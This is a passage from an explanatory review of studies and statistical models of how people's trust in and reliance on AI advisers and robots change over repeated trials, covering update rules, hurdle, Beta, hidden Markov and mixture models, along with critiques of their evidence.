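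But optimists would produce the same pattern by starting and finishing every task with high beliefs, even if nothing they learned in one task affected the next. When Biswas and colleagues compared people only with themselves, the 3 points shrank to 0.4, which they could not distinguish from zero. That comparison probably hides some real carry-over, because each person has only two transitions. If someone happens to start the second task with a high belief, that also raises their belief at the end of the task and makes their starting belief in the third task look low by comparison.

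The random order of the tasks allows a better test of carry-over. Opening beliefs were 0.9 points higher for every 10 points of accuracy the AI had shown in the previous task, so people who had just done the picture questions started about 5 points higher than people who had just done the grammar items. Some carry-over therefore seems real, although the original 3 points probably include lasting differences between people.

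### Two-thirds of the reports did not move

In *The Belief Update Gate*, published in August 2026, the same three researchers reanalysed the 7,200 trials and found that the reported belief did not change at all on 67.3% of them and changed by less than 5 points on 76.4%. So although a slope of about a half suggests a cautious learner who takes in every outcome but gives it half the weight it deserves, such a learner may not exist.

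An average can mislead here. For example, two hypothetical people might both start at 50% and see the AI get four answers in a row right. One stays at 50% throughout, while the other follows Bayes' rule with starting counts of 1 and 1 and rises to 67% after the first outcome.

| Right answers seen | Person who never moves | Person who jumps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 58% |
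| 2 | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| 4 | 50% | 83% | 67% |

Neither person behaves like the average in the last column, which looks like a learner who always updates half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. An assistant that planned around this average would expect the first person to change their mind when they never would, and would underestimate how strongly the second would react to an error.

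If the researcher drops the reports that stayed flat, the slope for these two people rises from 0.5 to 1. The slope in the real data rises in much the same way. It was 0.494 across all the trials the reanalysis could compare with the benchmark, and 0.682 without the ten-report series best described by a rule of no change. Among only the reports that changed, it was 0.949, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.08.

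### The two-part model

A hurdle model deals with this by asking two questions in turn: whether the report moves, and how far it goes if it does. Here y is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and b is the belief with which the person entered the trial, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first part is a logistic regression fitted to all 7,200 trials:

log-odds of moving = 1.33·|y − b| + other terms

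The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, so this part measures how surprising the outcome was. The second part is a linear regression fitted only to the 2,352 reports that moved:

change in belief = 0.19·(y − b) + other terms

This part keeps the sign of the gap, so it captures direction as well as size. It looks like exponential smoothing with a learning rate of 0.19. The other terms in both parts account for the entering belief, self-confidence, the task and the trial number.

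Suppose someone believes the AI is right 80% of the time and has a 25% chance of changing their report after a right answer. The gap between belief and outcome is 0.2 after a right answer and 0.8 after a wrong one, so the odds of a change are 2.2 times as high after a wrong answer, which raises the chance to 43%. Leaving the other terms aside, a report that changes will rise by about 4 points after a right answer and fall by about 15 after a wrong one. Multiplying chance by size gives an average rise of 1 point and an average fall of 6.5. These averages don't show that the report usually stays the same.

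The results hardly depend on how large a change must be to count as movement. Ignoring changes smaller than 5 points gave values of 1.56 and 0.23 for the two coefficients.

### What a flat report can hide

The slope of 0.949 covers only the trials on which people moved, and people are more likely to move when they have changed their minds a lot. It therefore cannot show that people follow Bayes' rule almost perfectly whenever they respond at all.

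For example, imagine that Bayes' rule calls for a rise of 4 points on each of five trials, but a person's private belief rises by only 2 points each time. The person moves the slider only when their belief is 10 points away from their last report, which happens on the fifth trial. Over the five trials, the report rises half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, but on the fifth trial alone it rises two and a half times as much as prescribed. In this case, the slope that includes the flat reports would be closer to how the person learns than the slope that excludes them. *The Belief Update Gate* therefore treats 0.949 as a description of the reports that moved and makes no claim about how people learn.

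People may also report no change because they round their answers to the nearest ten or are tired of the question. Rounding could explain many of these reports. When the researchers fitted ordinary Bayesian updating to people's reports, it predicted no change on only 5% of trials. A version that gave evidence less weight and rounded the answer predicted no change on 67%, almost exactly the observed share.

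Rounding is a less convincing explanation for people whose reports never moved in all 30 trials. The outcomes they saw were just as surprising as everyone else's, and their beliefs were about 30 points away from the AI's real accuracy at both the start and the end of a task, while other people's error shrank from 31 points to 21. Their delegation choices could help to settle whether they were learning, since someone who leaves the slider alone but stops delegating has evidently learned something. The reanalysis did not model belief reports and delegation together, so this remains open.

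### Eighteen candidate rules

The same researchers also fitted 18 update rules to each person's ten reports in each task. Thirteen rules generate the whole series from the opening belief. The other five predict only the next change from the person's actual last report, which is easier, so the main comparison leaves them out. The researchers selected the best rule using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards close fit and penalises each additional parameter.

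They then ran a model-recovery check on seven of the rules, with 25 simulated series of ten reports from each.

| Rule | Share of real series won | How often the procedure recovered it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief never changes | 35.5% | 60% |
| Error correction with separate learning rates for good and bad news | 26.1% | 40% |
| Bayes' rule, but only if the change exceeds a threshold | 5.0% | 48% |
| Bayes' rule with less weight on evidence, rounded | 4.6% | 4% |
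| Error correction with one learning rate (exponential smoothing) | 4.3% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule with less weight on evidence, held back by the last report | 3.8% | 16% |
| Bayes' rule with less weight on evidence, and less still on old outcomes | 3.7% | 4% |
| Bayes' rule with less weight on evidence | 2.7% | 8% |
| Plain Bayes' rule | 0.9% | not tested |

These results don't safely support most of the obvious reading, which is that a third of the series show no learning, a quarter show people who treat good and bad news differently, and hardly anyone follows a textbook rule. The procedure recovered four of the rules only 4% to 16% of the time, little better than picking from the list at random. Even the best rule's 60% recovery rate comes from 15 successes out of 25, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The no-change rule also has an advantage because it has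 no parameters for the BIC to penalise.

Which rule does best also depends on which rules are compared. When the researchers compared all 18, the rule with separate learning rates was best for only 13.4% of the series. A rule that allows people to respond differently before and after a breakpoint came second, at 15.4%.

The label for flat series seems to capture something lasting about a person. When a person's series in two tasks were both labelled flat, the series in the third task was also labelled flat 82% of the time, compared with 11% when neither was. Forty-two of the 240 people had flat series in all three tasks. This is good evidence that people differ, whatever caused the flat reports.

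Ten trials per task are too few to distinguish people who ignore the evidence from people who round their reports or wait for a bigger surprise before changing them. They are also too few to show whether a person's rule changes with experience. People changed their reports on about 37% of the first three trials and on 29% to 33% of the later ones, but a fixed rule could also produce that decline as beliefs settle.

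### Longer records and a two-speed rule

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments that had much longer records. In total, 240 students classified ships with the help of an automated aid and, after every ship, used a slider to estimate the chance that the aid would be right next time. Each student gave 120 or 160 estimates. In seven of the eight conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning. The slider went back to 50% before each estimate, so repeating the last answer took about as much effort as changing it.

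Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each student's estimates. An error-correcting rule with two speeds fitted best overall in seven conditions. Under this rule, the student keeps a slow running estimate, with a learning rate of 0.01 to 0.04, and a fast one, with an average rate between 0.11 and 0.44 depending on the condition. The student reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case the student reports the fast one.

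Suppose both estimates start at 80%, the learning rates are 0.03 and 0.4, and the threshold is 30 points. After one error, the slow estimate is 78% and the fast one is 48%. The gap is just under 30 points, so the student answers 78%. After a second error, the estimates are 75% and 29%, and the student answers 29%. One success then brings them to 76% and 57%, and the student answers 76%. A fixed equation can therefore produce sudden jumps and quick recoveries, so a jump alone is not enough to conclude that a person has changed their rule.

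The best-fitting model still varied from student to student. For 83% of students, one model fit clearly better than the others, but the two-speed rule was that model for only 17% to 48% of these students, depending on the condition. In the condition where the aid's reliability dipped only slightly, a model with no learning fit best for 47%. The true share of students whose answers stayed flat may have been higher, because the researchers excluded 20 students who gave long runs of the same answer or mostly left the slider at 50%.

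The plain Beta-count rule, a Bayesian model that counts every outcome equally, was the best-fitting model for no more than 9% of participants in any condition. The figure was only 4% even when the aid's reliability stayed at 75% throughout. People gave recent outcomes extra weight in that condition too, although they had no need to.

### Where simple rules did well

By contrast, Li and Steyvers's error-correcting rule reproduced the learning of 200 people over 50 trials in their March 2026 experiment. On each trial, people watched coloured dots for a second, then saw the AI's choice of the more common colour and its confidence in that choice. There were equal numbers of each colour, so people could judge whether the AI was right only by learning what its confidence meant. The AI was right half the time.

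People's accuracy rose substantially between the first ten trials and the last ten. It went from 62% to 86% with ordinary confidence scores, from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI, from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one, and from 42% to 69% with reversed scores. People answered "correct" or "wrong" instead of moving a slider, so rounding could not hide their learning.

The task also suited a simple rule because feedback was immediate and the AI's confidence was so informative that a perfect judge would have been right 97% of the time. Li and Steyvers compared their rule with chance but not with other rules, so a rule with a threshold might have done equally well. Error correction is sufficient to reproduce the average learning curves in this setting, but people in the other experiments may have learned differently.

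With reversed scores, the people who learned the reversal ended up giving the AI's confidence a weight of −2.15, while the rest ended at 0.01. The average across everyone was −1.2, which looks like partial learning but describes neither group well. Models that sort people into types or hidden states are meant to capture such splits.

Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*) looked for a similar split in how people take advice and mostly did not find one. Their 89 participants estimated how much of a display was blue or orange, saw a machine's estimate, and answered again, on about 84 trials each. Love and colleagues plotted each person's answers to distinguish people who compromised from those who ignored the machine on some trials and copied it on others. They judged that most people compromised, moving their estimates a steady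 fraction of the way towards the machine's.

They also tested whether that fraction changed when the advice was far from the person's first answer. A constant fraction fitted best for 63 of the 89 people in the first phase and 50 in the last, but for only 36 in both. Love and colleagues suggest that people settled on one strategy because every trial was alike and feedback was immediate. Earlier researchers had found that people switched between compromising, copying the advice and ignoring it when the questions varied and there was no feedback.

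Comparing first and final answers can also miss some learning. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, reports that people who rated companies' credit over 30 rounds gradually made first guesses closer to the AI's, though they still leaned towards their own first estimate when revising it. People whose first guesses have moved closer to the AI's have less to revise, so a measure based on revisions will understate the AI's influence.

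### Do failures weigh more than successes?

In most of these experiments, trust falls further after a failure than it rises after a success. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) had 50 licensed pharmacists check pills with an AI that was right 79% of the time. Their trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, moved by an average of 3.0 points after a correct output and 15.8 after a wrong one.

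As in the picture-recognition experiment, surprise alone could explain much of this difference. Exponential smoothing would give exactly these figures at a trust level of 84 and a learning rate of 19%. At a trust level of 79, which matches the AI's accuracy, failures would still move trust almost four times as much as successes. The pharmacists' reactions also shrank with experience, which the Beta-count rule predicts but smoothing does not.

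The extra weight people give to failures looks smaller when researchers control for how surprising each outcome is. In *The Belief Update Gate*, the odds that a report changed were 12% lower after a right answer than after an equally surprising wrong one. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, the asymmetry reversed with the underconfident AI.

Love and colleagues offer a simple reason why trust might be quicker to lose than to gain. In the first phase of their experiment, the machine's estimates were always within 1.5 percentage points of the truth, while in the second they could be up to 10 points off. Someone who thinks the machine is always close has to give up that belief after one large error. Someone who thinks it is erratic learns less from one close estimate, because about 15% of an erratic machine's estimates would be that close anyway. This explanation doesn't assume that people are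 especially averse to failure.

People can also keep relying less on a machine after its accuracy recovers. They moved 57% of the way towards the machine's estimate in the first phase, 32% in the second, and 46% in the third, when it was as accurate as in the first. Their own first answers had improved by then, which would justify relying on it a little less. But their final answers were worse than in the first phase, so they had become too cautious about using its estimates.

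The kind of failure also affects how far trust falls, which is a problem for any rule that codes every failure as 0. In one version of the pharmacy task, the AI spoke up only when it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision. Trust fell by about 7 points more when the AI wrongly challenged a pharmacist who had accepted the right drug than when the pharmacist rejected the right drug and the AI stayed silent. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 1 to 14 points.

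Some AI successes even lower trust. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, pharmacists who saw a chart of the AI's uncertainty trusted it less after it had correctly rejected a wrong drug. A rule in which a success can only raise trust cannot reproduce this.

### Early errors and first impressions

An early error could matter more than a later one by causing a larger immediate drop in reliance on the AI or by leaving reliance lower long afterwards. The Beta-count rule allows for the larger immediate drop, but neither it nor exponential smoothing allows an early error to have a larger lasting effect than a later one.

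Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* describes research in which people were more likely to lose trust in an AI that made early errors, even if it was accurate afterwards, and were generally forgiving of later errors. This suggests that early errors do lasting damage to trust. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* includes an experiment with early and late errors in a series of legal decisions, and there the damage seems to be temporary. People could rely on the AI too much or too little for a while after their first experiences, but trust could recover. A temporary effect is compatible with a fixed update rule whose learning rate declines.

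In a trivia experiment at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2025), people's ratings of their trust in a language model dropped immediately after an error and recovered far more slowly than their ratings of how reliable its answers were. Three attempts to repair the damage made no difference to the recovery. A model with a single state would need at least a second learning rate to follow both ratings.

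Experiments on the timing of errors also have to separate the effect of an error's position from the effect of the cases around it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, clinicians' trust declined over one series of 21 cases but stayed fairly steady over another. Clinicians also rated wrong recommendations lower before receiving feedback on them, so they were judging the advice on its content as well as on the AI's record. An update rule whose only input is whether each answer was right or wrong cannot represent that judgement.

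## Models fitted to individual people

The people in these experiments responded so differently that one set of parameter values could not describe them all. Most people leave too short a record for researchers to estimate their starting level, learning rate and other parameters separately, so researchers combine each person's data with everyone else's.

### Why short records are a problem

Suppose a bookkeeper lets seven of ten entries through unchecked. The natural estimate of their reliance rate is 0.7, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.89 (a 95% interval by Wilson's method). The bookkeeper might usually check more than half of all entries, or only one in nine. Even with 70 unchecked entries in 100, the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.78.

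Short records also make people look more different than they are. If 100 bookkeepers each had a 0.7 chance of letting any given entry through, about 15 would let through five or fewer out of ten, and another 15 would let through nine or ten. A researcher who fitted a model to each bookkeeper separately would find cautious and trusting types, even though all 100 were identical.

Partial pooling reduces this problem by drawing each person's estimate towards the group's. For a simple rate of reliance, it works as if the person had made some extra choices at the group's average rate:

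estimate = (reliant choices + n₀ × group average) / (all choices + n₀)

The number of extra choices, n₀, depends on how much people differ. If m is the group average and v is the variance of people's true rates, then n₀ = m(1 − m)/v − 1. If the average is 0.5 and the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.15, n₀ is about 10 and the estimate for seven choices in ten is 0.6. For 70 in 100 it is 0.68, because the group average counts for less as the person's own record grows. If people differed less, with a standard deviation of 0.05, n₀ would be 99 and the estimate for seven in ten would be 0.52.

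Partial pooling assumes that the group is a fair guide to the person, and usually that people are normally distributed around one average. It works badly when a group contains two distinct kinds of people. In Li and Steyvers's experiment with reversed confidence scores, for example, pulling the estimate for someone with little data towards the overall average would give a result that fits neither the people who learned the reversal nor those who didn't. Partial pooling also makes unusual people look too ordinary until there is a lot of data on them, although it lowers the average error across everyone.

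### The personalised Beta model

Guo and Yang gave each person their own version of the Beta-count rule, with four numbers to estimate: the two starting counts and the weights on successes and failures. They began with earlier users of the same robot and found the four numbers that made each user's trust ratings most probable. The spread of these numbers across users became the prior, a description of which values are common. For a new user, the method picks the four numbers that maximise

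fit to the new user's own ratings + log of the prior

where the fit is the sum of the log-probabilities of the ratings. With few ratings the prior dominates, and with many the user's own ratings do, so this is a form of partial pooling. Guo and Yang treated the four numbers as unrelated to one another because they had too few people to estimate the links between them. The estimates change only when the user reports their trust again. Between reports, the model predicts trust from the robot's successes and failures alone.

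Guo and Yang tested the model by leaving out each of the 39 drone operators in turn and treating the other 38 as the earlier users. The person left out rated their trust after each of the first ten trials and after every tenth trial after that. The average error of 0.072 reported earlier comes from this test. They compared the model with the version of Lee and Moray's model and with Optimo, a probabilistic model that treats trust as a hidden variable, which had an error of 0.139. Optimo normally also uses people's interventions, such as taking over from the robot, but they removed these so that all three models had the same inputs.

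The model's accuracy depended on when people reported their trust. The error fell to 0.059 when they reported it every second trial and rose to 0.085 when they reported it only every 25th trial. Extending the initial run of reports from 10 to 40 trials lowered the error only to 0.068. Both the frequent reports and the long initial run give the model around 50 ratings per person, so spreading the ratings out seems to help. This would be expected if each person's four numbers drifted during the session, although the two tests also covered different trials.

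It is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from personalising the model, because Guo and Yang did not test the Beta rule with the same parameters for everyone. They also did not test a forecast that repeated each person's last report, which might have done well since most people's trust settled.

The researchers then sorted the participants into three types. Bayesian decision makers changed their trust in line with the robot's performance and became steadier with experience. Oscillators' trust kept fluctuating, and disbelievers' trust stayed low. They sorted people with a standard clustering method, using each person's average log trust, which separates out people who almost always report very low trust, and the model's prediction error for that person.

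The second feature makes the types partly circular, because an "oscillator" is anyone whose ratings the Beta rule predicts badly, whatever the reason. If someone followed Strickland and colleagues' two-speed rule exactly, their ratings would jump suddenly and recover quickly, and they could be classed as an oscillator despite following a fixed equation. So could someone who reacted strongly to one kind of error and ignored another.

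Later studies found the same three types. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, had 45 people search 100 simulated houses with a drone that recommended when to send in an armoured vehicle. The vehicle protected the soldier but took extra time, so they counted a recommendation as a success if following it gave a better immediate score than doing the opposite. The personalised Beta model had an average error of 0.127, and the oscillators were harder to predict than the others. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) reports three types among people working with an automated threat detector.

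Both studies clustered people by the same two features as Guo and Yang, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Any sample is likely to split this way if it includes some trusting and some distrustful people whom the rule predicts well, and some people whom it predicts badly. Bhat and colleagues conclude that people in different categories need different models, which seems a better use of the oscillator group than treating it as a personality type.

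### A regression that explains 70% of the variance

A model can also predict trust fairly well without any theory of how people update it. In *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) asked 53 people to look for soldiers in pictures, with advice from an AI. The participants searched 30 pictures in each of five sessions, two days apart, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 four times per session. The day after each session, they received a ranking alone, a ranking with performance scores, or a ranking with explained examples, depending on their group.

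Fer and colleagues fitted six standard regression methods to the ratings. The inputs included the person's first trust rating, the type of feedback, and how often the AI had disagreed with the person's first answer. Plain linear regression explained 52% of the variance, and a decision tree, which reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, explained 65%. Adding running totals of past disagreements, agreements and feedback raised the tree's figure to about 70%, with a typical error of 0.65 points. Predicting the average rating for everyone would have given an error of about 1.2 points.

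The 70% figure comes from predicting held-out ratings, apparently from people whose other ratings were in the training data. The researchers split the data into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine. One input was the participant's number, which can help only if the training data contain other ratings from the same participant. Without this input, the figure dropped from 69.9% to 60.7%. Even 60.7% may be too high for predicting a new person's ratings, because the first trust rating and the other inputs could partly identify a participant. If the split was random, the training data also included ratings from later sessions, which made the test easier than predicting future ratings from past ones.

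Much of the model's success comes from people's trust staying roughly where it started. When Fer and colleagues removed the first trust rating, the explained variance fell to 52.0%. They had also dropped the first session because ratings varied so much in it, although a model of changing trust has the most to explain there. A simple regression may well be good enough to predict a familiar user's next rating.

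### Hidden trust states

The Beta rule represents trust as a number that changes slightly after each outcome. A hidden Markov model instead places the person in one of a few unobserved states, such as low or high trust, and uses people's choices to estimate the probability of moving between them.

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, built a model of this kind from three sets of probabilities:

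P(first state, given the person's background and the first task)

P(next state, given the present state, the new task and the last outcome)

P(accepting the AI's answer, given the state, the task and the last outcome)

The last outcome records both whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its answer. Li and colleagues used logistic regressions to calculate the probabilities and estimated all the parameters together, choosing the values that made people's observed choices most likely.

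*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) models people with two trust states, high and low. Participants could either send a hospital robot to deliver medicine by itself or steer it by hand. For simple deliveries, the estimated probability of sending the robot by itself was 1.0 in the high state and 0.51 in the low state. After a success, a person in the high state stayed there, and a person in the low state moved up with probability 0.21.

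Suppose the model gives someone a 50% chance of being in the high-trust state, and the person sends the robot on a simple delivery. That choice is more likely under high trust, so the chance rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.51), or 66%. If the delivery succeeds, the chance rises further to 73%, and the predicted probability of sending the robot next time is 87%. If the delivery fails and the robot gives a short explanation, a person in the high-trust state stays there with probability 0.83, and a person in the low-trust state cannot move up. The chance of high trust then falls to 55%, and the predicted probability of sending the robot next time is 78%.

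Li and colleagues' model uses the same probabilities for everyone with the same background and circumstances. People still behave differently because their histories put them in different states, and the same success can affect someone in a low-trust state differently from someone in a high-trust state. The model therefore adapts to each person's history, but it doesn't give anyone a personal learning rate. Li and colleagues left fitting different types of people to future work.

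The researchers tested the model on 245 people recruited online, who used seven facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant did 20 tasks with an AI that was right on 15 of them. Participants learned immediately after each task whether their own answer was correct. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their group. The best-scoring version of the model had three states, which the researchers labelled low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each state accepted the AI's answers.

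The comparison models were logistic regression, two machine-learning methods (boosted decision trees and a neural network for sequences), a model in which people weigh the expected gains and losses of accepting, and a linear trust rule with cumulative trust and bias. Li and colleagues fitted each model to data from four-fifths of the people and used it to predict the choices of the rest. They scored predictions for individuals with macro-F1, which weights acceptances and rejections equally.

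The hidden Markov model performed best, but its margin is hard to judge because the paper shows the individual scores in a chart and doesn't give the numbers. The linear trust rule sometimes matched the hidden Markov model at predicting how many people would accept the AI's answer on each task, but it was significantly worse at predicting which people would. Part of the hidden Markov model's advantage could come from having more information, since the logistic regression and the boosted trees used only the previous outcome.

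The estimated transitions don't always look like changes in trust. Among people in the low state who had accepted the AI's answer, the chance of moving up to the medium state was 23 percentage points lower if the answer had been right than if it had been wrong. This may be because the last outcome also affects choices directly in this model, so its effects on transitions and choices can partly cancel out. Removing the last outcome from either part of the model significantly worsened its predictions. Other estimates are more intuitive, such as people being slightly more likely to stay in the same state when mistakes were expensive.

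Later researchers have mostly applied such models to robots. *When To Seek Help* (2024) describes a two-state model of people supervising a robot, in which task difficulty affects both their trust and their decision to rely on the robot. Mangalindan and colleagues used their model to compare what a robot might say after a failure. A long explanation restored high trust with probability 0.10 and an apology with a promise with probability 0.04, while a short explanation or a denial never restored it. When trust was already high, denial was the most likely to preserve it, with probability 0.88.

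These estimates are rough because they come from only 16 people with 60 trials each, whose data the researchers pooled into one set of probabilities. The robot failed a quarter of the time, so each of the four messages followed at most about 60 failures. "Low trust" is also hard to interpret because of the scoring. Sending the robot earned 12.5 points on average and steering it by hand earned 30, so someone who had worked this out would steer by hand even if they completely trusted the robot's stated abilities. Somewhat reassuringly, Mangalindan and colleagues report that the inferred states agreed with people's own trust ratings.

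*Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li and Lu, 2024) modelled how each form of AI assistance changes the weight people give to different pieces of information, and found that the effects varied with people's cognitive styles.

### Inferring reliance without a first answer

In the income experiment, people saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so a matching answer counted as acceptance even if the person would have given it anyway. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, developed a model that separates switching to the AI's answer from agreeing with it independently. It estimates how the person would have answered alone and uses this to infer how often they switched.

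The unaided answer comes from an item-response model, a tool from educational testing. The probability p that a person answers correctly alone depends on their ability a, the item's difficulty d, and how sharply the item distinguishes able from less able people, s:

log-odds of p = s·a − d

If the unaided answer would differ from the AI's, the person switches to the AI's answer with probability q. When the AI is right, the person can therefore end up right in two ways, by knowing the answer or by switching:

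P(final answer is right) = p + (1 − p)·q

Suppose someone would get 60% of certain pictures right alone, and gets 85% right when the AI is right and its answer is visible. Let q be the fraction of cases in which they switch to the AI's answer when they would otherwise have disagreed with it. Then 0.85 = 0.6 + 0.4q, so q is only about 0.63, even though the person agrees with the AI 85% of the time.

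Tejeda and colleagues had 60 people sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as boats and bears. Each person did 192 trials with an AI's advice on the screen and 64 without. The AI was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate, depending on the group. Each person could have 12 different switching probabilities, one for each combination of three levels of their own confidence and four levels of the AI's. That leaves an average of 16 assisted trials per probability, and only those where the person would have disagreed with the AI provide information about switching.

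The researchers therefore used partial pooling. They assumed that for each combination of confidence levels, the log-odds of people's switching probabilities followed a bell curve around the group's average. Because people seldom chose "medium", they also required the switching probability to only rise or only fall as the person's confidence rose. The inferred strategies made sense, with people switching more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when the AI was more accurate overall.

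To check these results, Tejeda and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 75 other people answered before seeing the advice, so that switching was visible. The observed strategies followed the same pattern as the inferred ones, though the exact values differed. This comparison with a direct measurement is a stronger check than a good fit. The model also reproduced the main trends in held-out trials but somewhat underestimated how much the AI's advice improved people's accuracy. The researchers did not compare it with simpler models, such as one with a single switching rate for each person, so it isn't clear that all 12 probabilities are necessary.

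The model describes a settled strategy but not how people arrive at it. Li and Steyvers's error-correcting rule, which gives each person their own starting point and learning rate, is one way to add that process. *A race to belief* (2025) extends the hierarchical approach to university students choosing between AI and human informants. It uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until it is strong enough for a decision. The study uses partial pooling instead of fitting each student separately because pooling gives more precise individual estimates and lets researchers relate them to other measurements.

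### Mixtures of strategies

Partial pooling with a single bell curve assumes that people differ by degree, whereas a mixture model assumes that they use a few distinct strategies and estimates what those strategies are and how common each is. *Mix and Match* (Lu et al., 2024) proposed a mixture model as an alternative to models of an average decision-maker.

Under each strategy, the person forms a judgement from the facts of the case, then sees the AI's answer and its confidence. They average their own judgement with the AI's confidence to get c, their confidence that the AI is right, and compare the expected values of accepting and rejecting its answer. The strategies differ in β, the perceived penalty for a wrong decision, and δ, the sensitivity to differences in value.

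P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−δ × (value of accepting − value of rejecting)))

The mixture's prediction is the average of the strategies' predictions, weighted by how likely each strategy is to be responsible for that decision.

Lu and colleagues fitted the model to three existing datasets. They found two strategies for predicting diabetes (with shares of 26% and 74%), two for predicting income (13% and 87%) and three of roughly equal size for judging loan risk. In every dataset, the strategies with a higher perceived penalty also had a higher sensitivity.

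That link may be less informative than it seems. The model borrows from an earlier cost-benefit model in which a right decision adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts the penalty β. If the mixture values decisions in the same way, the difference in value is (1 + β)(2c − 1), so β and δ affect choices only through the product δ(1 + β). Researchers could then use choices to estimate how steeply acceptance rises with confidence, but could not separate fear of mistakes (β) from sensitivity (δ). With the diabetes estimates, people using the more common strategy would accept the AI's answer 86% of the time at a confidence of 0.6 and 14% of the time at 0.4. People using the less common strategy would respond less to confidence, accepting it 71% and 29% of the time.

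The table compares the mixture with whichever of six other models did best on each measure. Log loss is lower when a model assigned higher probability to the decisions people made.

| Task | Log loss, mixture | Log loss, best rival | Accuracy, mixture | Accuracy, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan risk | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.632 | 0.646 |
| Diabetes | 0.413 | 0.446 | 0.770 | 0.754 |
| Income | 0.656 | 0.704 | 0.805 | 0.826 |

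The mixture had the lowest log loss on all three tasks but the highest accuracy only on diabetes. Lu and colleagues also report the best F1 scores on every task, but these are less convincing. On loans, an F1 of 0.774 with an accuracy of 0.632 is what a model would score if it predicted the more common response almost every time. On income, the ordinary F1 cannot exceed 0.892 with an accuracy of 0.805, so the reported 0.913 must come from a different calculation or a mistake. They tested only versions with two to six strategies, so the comparison doesn't show how much the mixture improves on a single-strategy version.

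Lu and colleagues' model assigns strategies to decisions, although they write about types of decision-maker. For a new case, it calculates the weights from similar cases in the training data and does not use the person's earlier behaviour. The 74% share therefore means that one strategy accounts for about three-quarters of the diabetes decisions, and a single person could use both strategies. Allowing people to switch strategies is realistic, but it means that the results are not evidence of lasting differences between people.

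### Which rule fits which person

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compared rival rules person by person in a larger experiment. Each of the 377 participants saw 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, they stated the probability that the person was over 21, saw whether an AI judged the person "more likely" over or under 21, and could then revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time.

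The simplest rule they tested has one parameter, w. If the person already leans the same way as the AI, nothing changes. Otherwise the person moves part of the way towards 50%:

new belief = w × old belief + (1 − w) × 0.5

A rival rule with three parameters modifies Bayes' rule so that people can give too much or too little weight to the AI and to their own first answer. Its predictions differ most from the one-parameter rule's when the AI contradicts someone who is nearly certain. When people had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less (2.5% on average) and the AI disagreed, they raised their estimate to 32% on average. With parameters fitted to the whole group, the one-parameter rule predicts 29% for a starting belief of 2.5%, and the Bayesian rule predicts 10%.

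Kovach and colleagues fitted each rule to 70% of the answers and tested it on the rest, first with the same parameters for everybody and then with separate parameters for each person. They also tested a four-parameter rule in which people always move part of the way towards a fixed belief, and a three-parameter version of the simple rule in which the stopping point can vary instead of being fixed at 50%.

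| Rule | Parameters | Held-out error, same for everyone | Held-out error, fitted to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible Bayesian | 3 | 0.0402 | 0.0256 |
| Move towards a fixed belief | 4 | 0.0336 | 0.0159 |
| Move towards 50% | 1 | 0.0336 | 0.0221 |
| Move towards a variable stopping point | 3 | 0.0330 | 0.0158 |

With the same parameters for everyone, the one-parameter rule did as well as the four-parameter one on mean squared error, and adding a variable stopping point lowered its error by only 2%. Fitting the one-parameter rule to each person lowered the error by 34%, and fitting it to each person with a variable stopping point lowered it by 53%. The extra parameters therefore helped much more in describing individuals than in describing the group.

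No rule was best for most people. The version with a variable stopping point had the lowest error for 32% of them, the flexible Bayesian rule for another 32%, the one-parameter rule for 23% and the fixed-belief rule for 13%. When Kovach and colleagues estimated a mixture of two types, they put 32.5% of people in the Bayesian group and 67.5% in the group with a variable stopping point. The recovery check on the 18 update rules showed that such individual labels can be unreliable, but these are based on 160 answers per person, much more data than a ten-trial series provides. The shares in both comparisons include the 8.5% of people who never changed an answer. All of these rules can fit those people by giving the AI no weight.

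The experiment measures how people use a single piece of advice, and shows little about how their reliance changes over time. Participants moved on to the next photograph without learning who had been right, and they revised their answers in much the same way throughout. Each person's parameters were also estimated from about 112 of their answers, then used to predict their other answers. An assistant would have far less data on a new user, so it would have to start from the group's parameters or from something else it knew about the person.

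## Personality, attitudes and other traits as predictors

A questionnaire could help a model to predict how a new user will behave before they have made any choices, if people with certain traits rely on AI in characteristic ways. A trait could enter the model in two places:

starting value = group average + b × trait

learning rate = group average + c × trait

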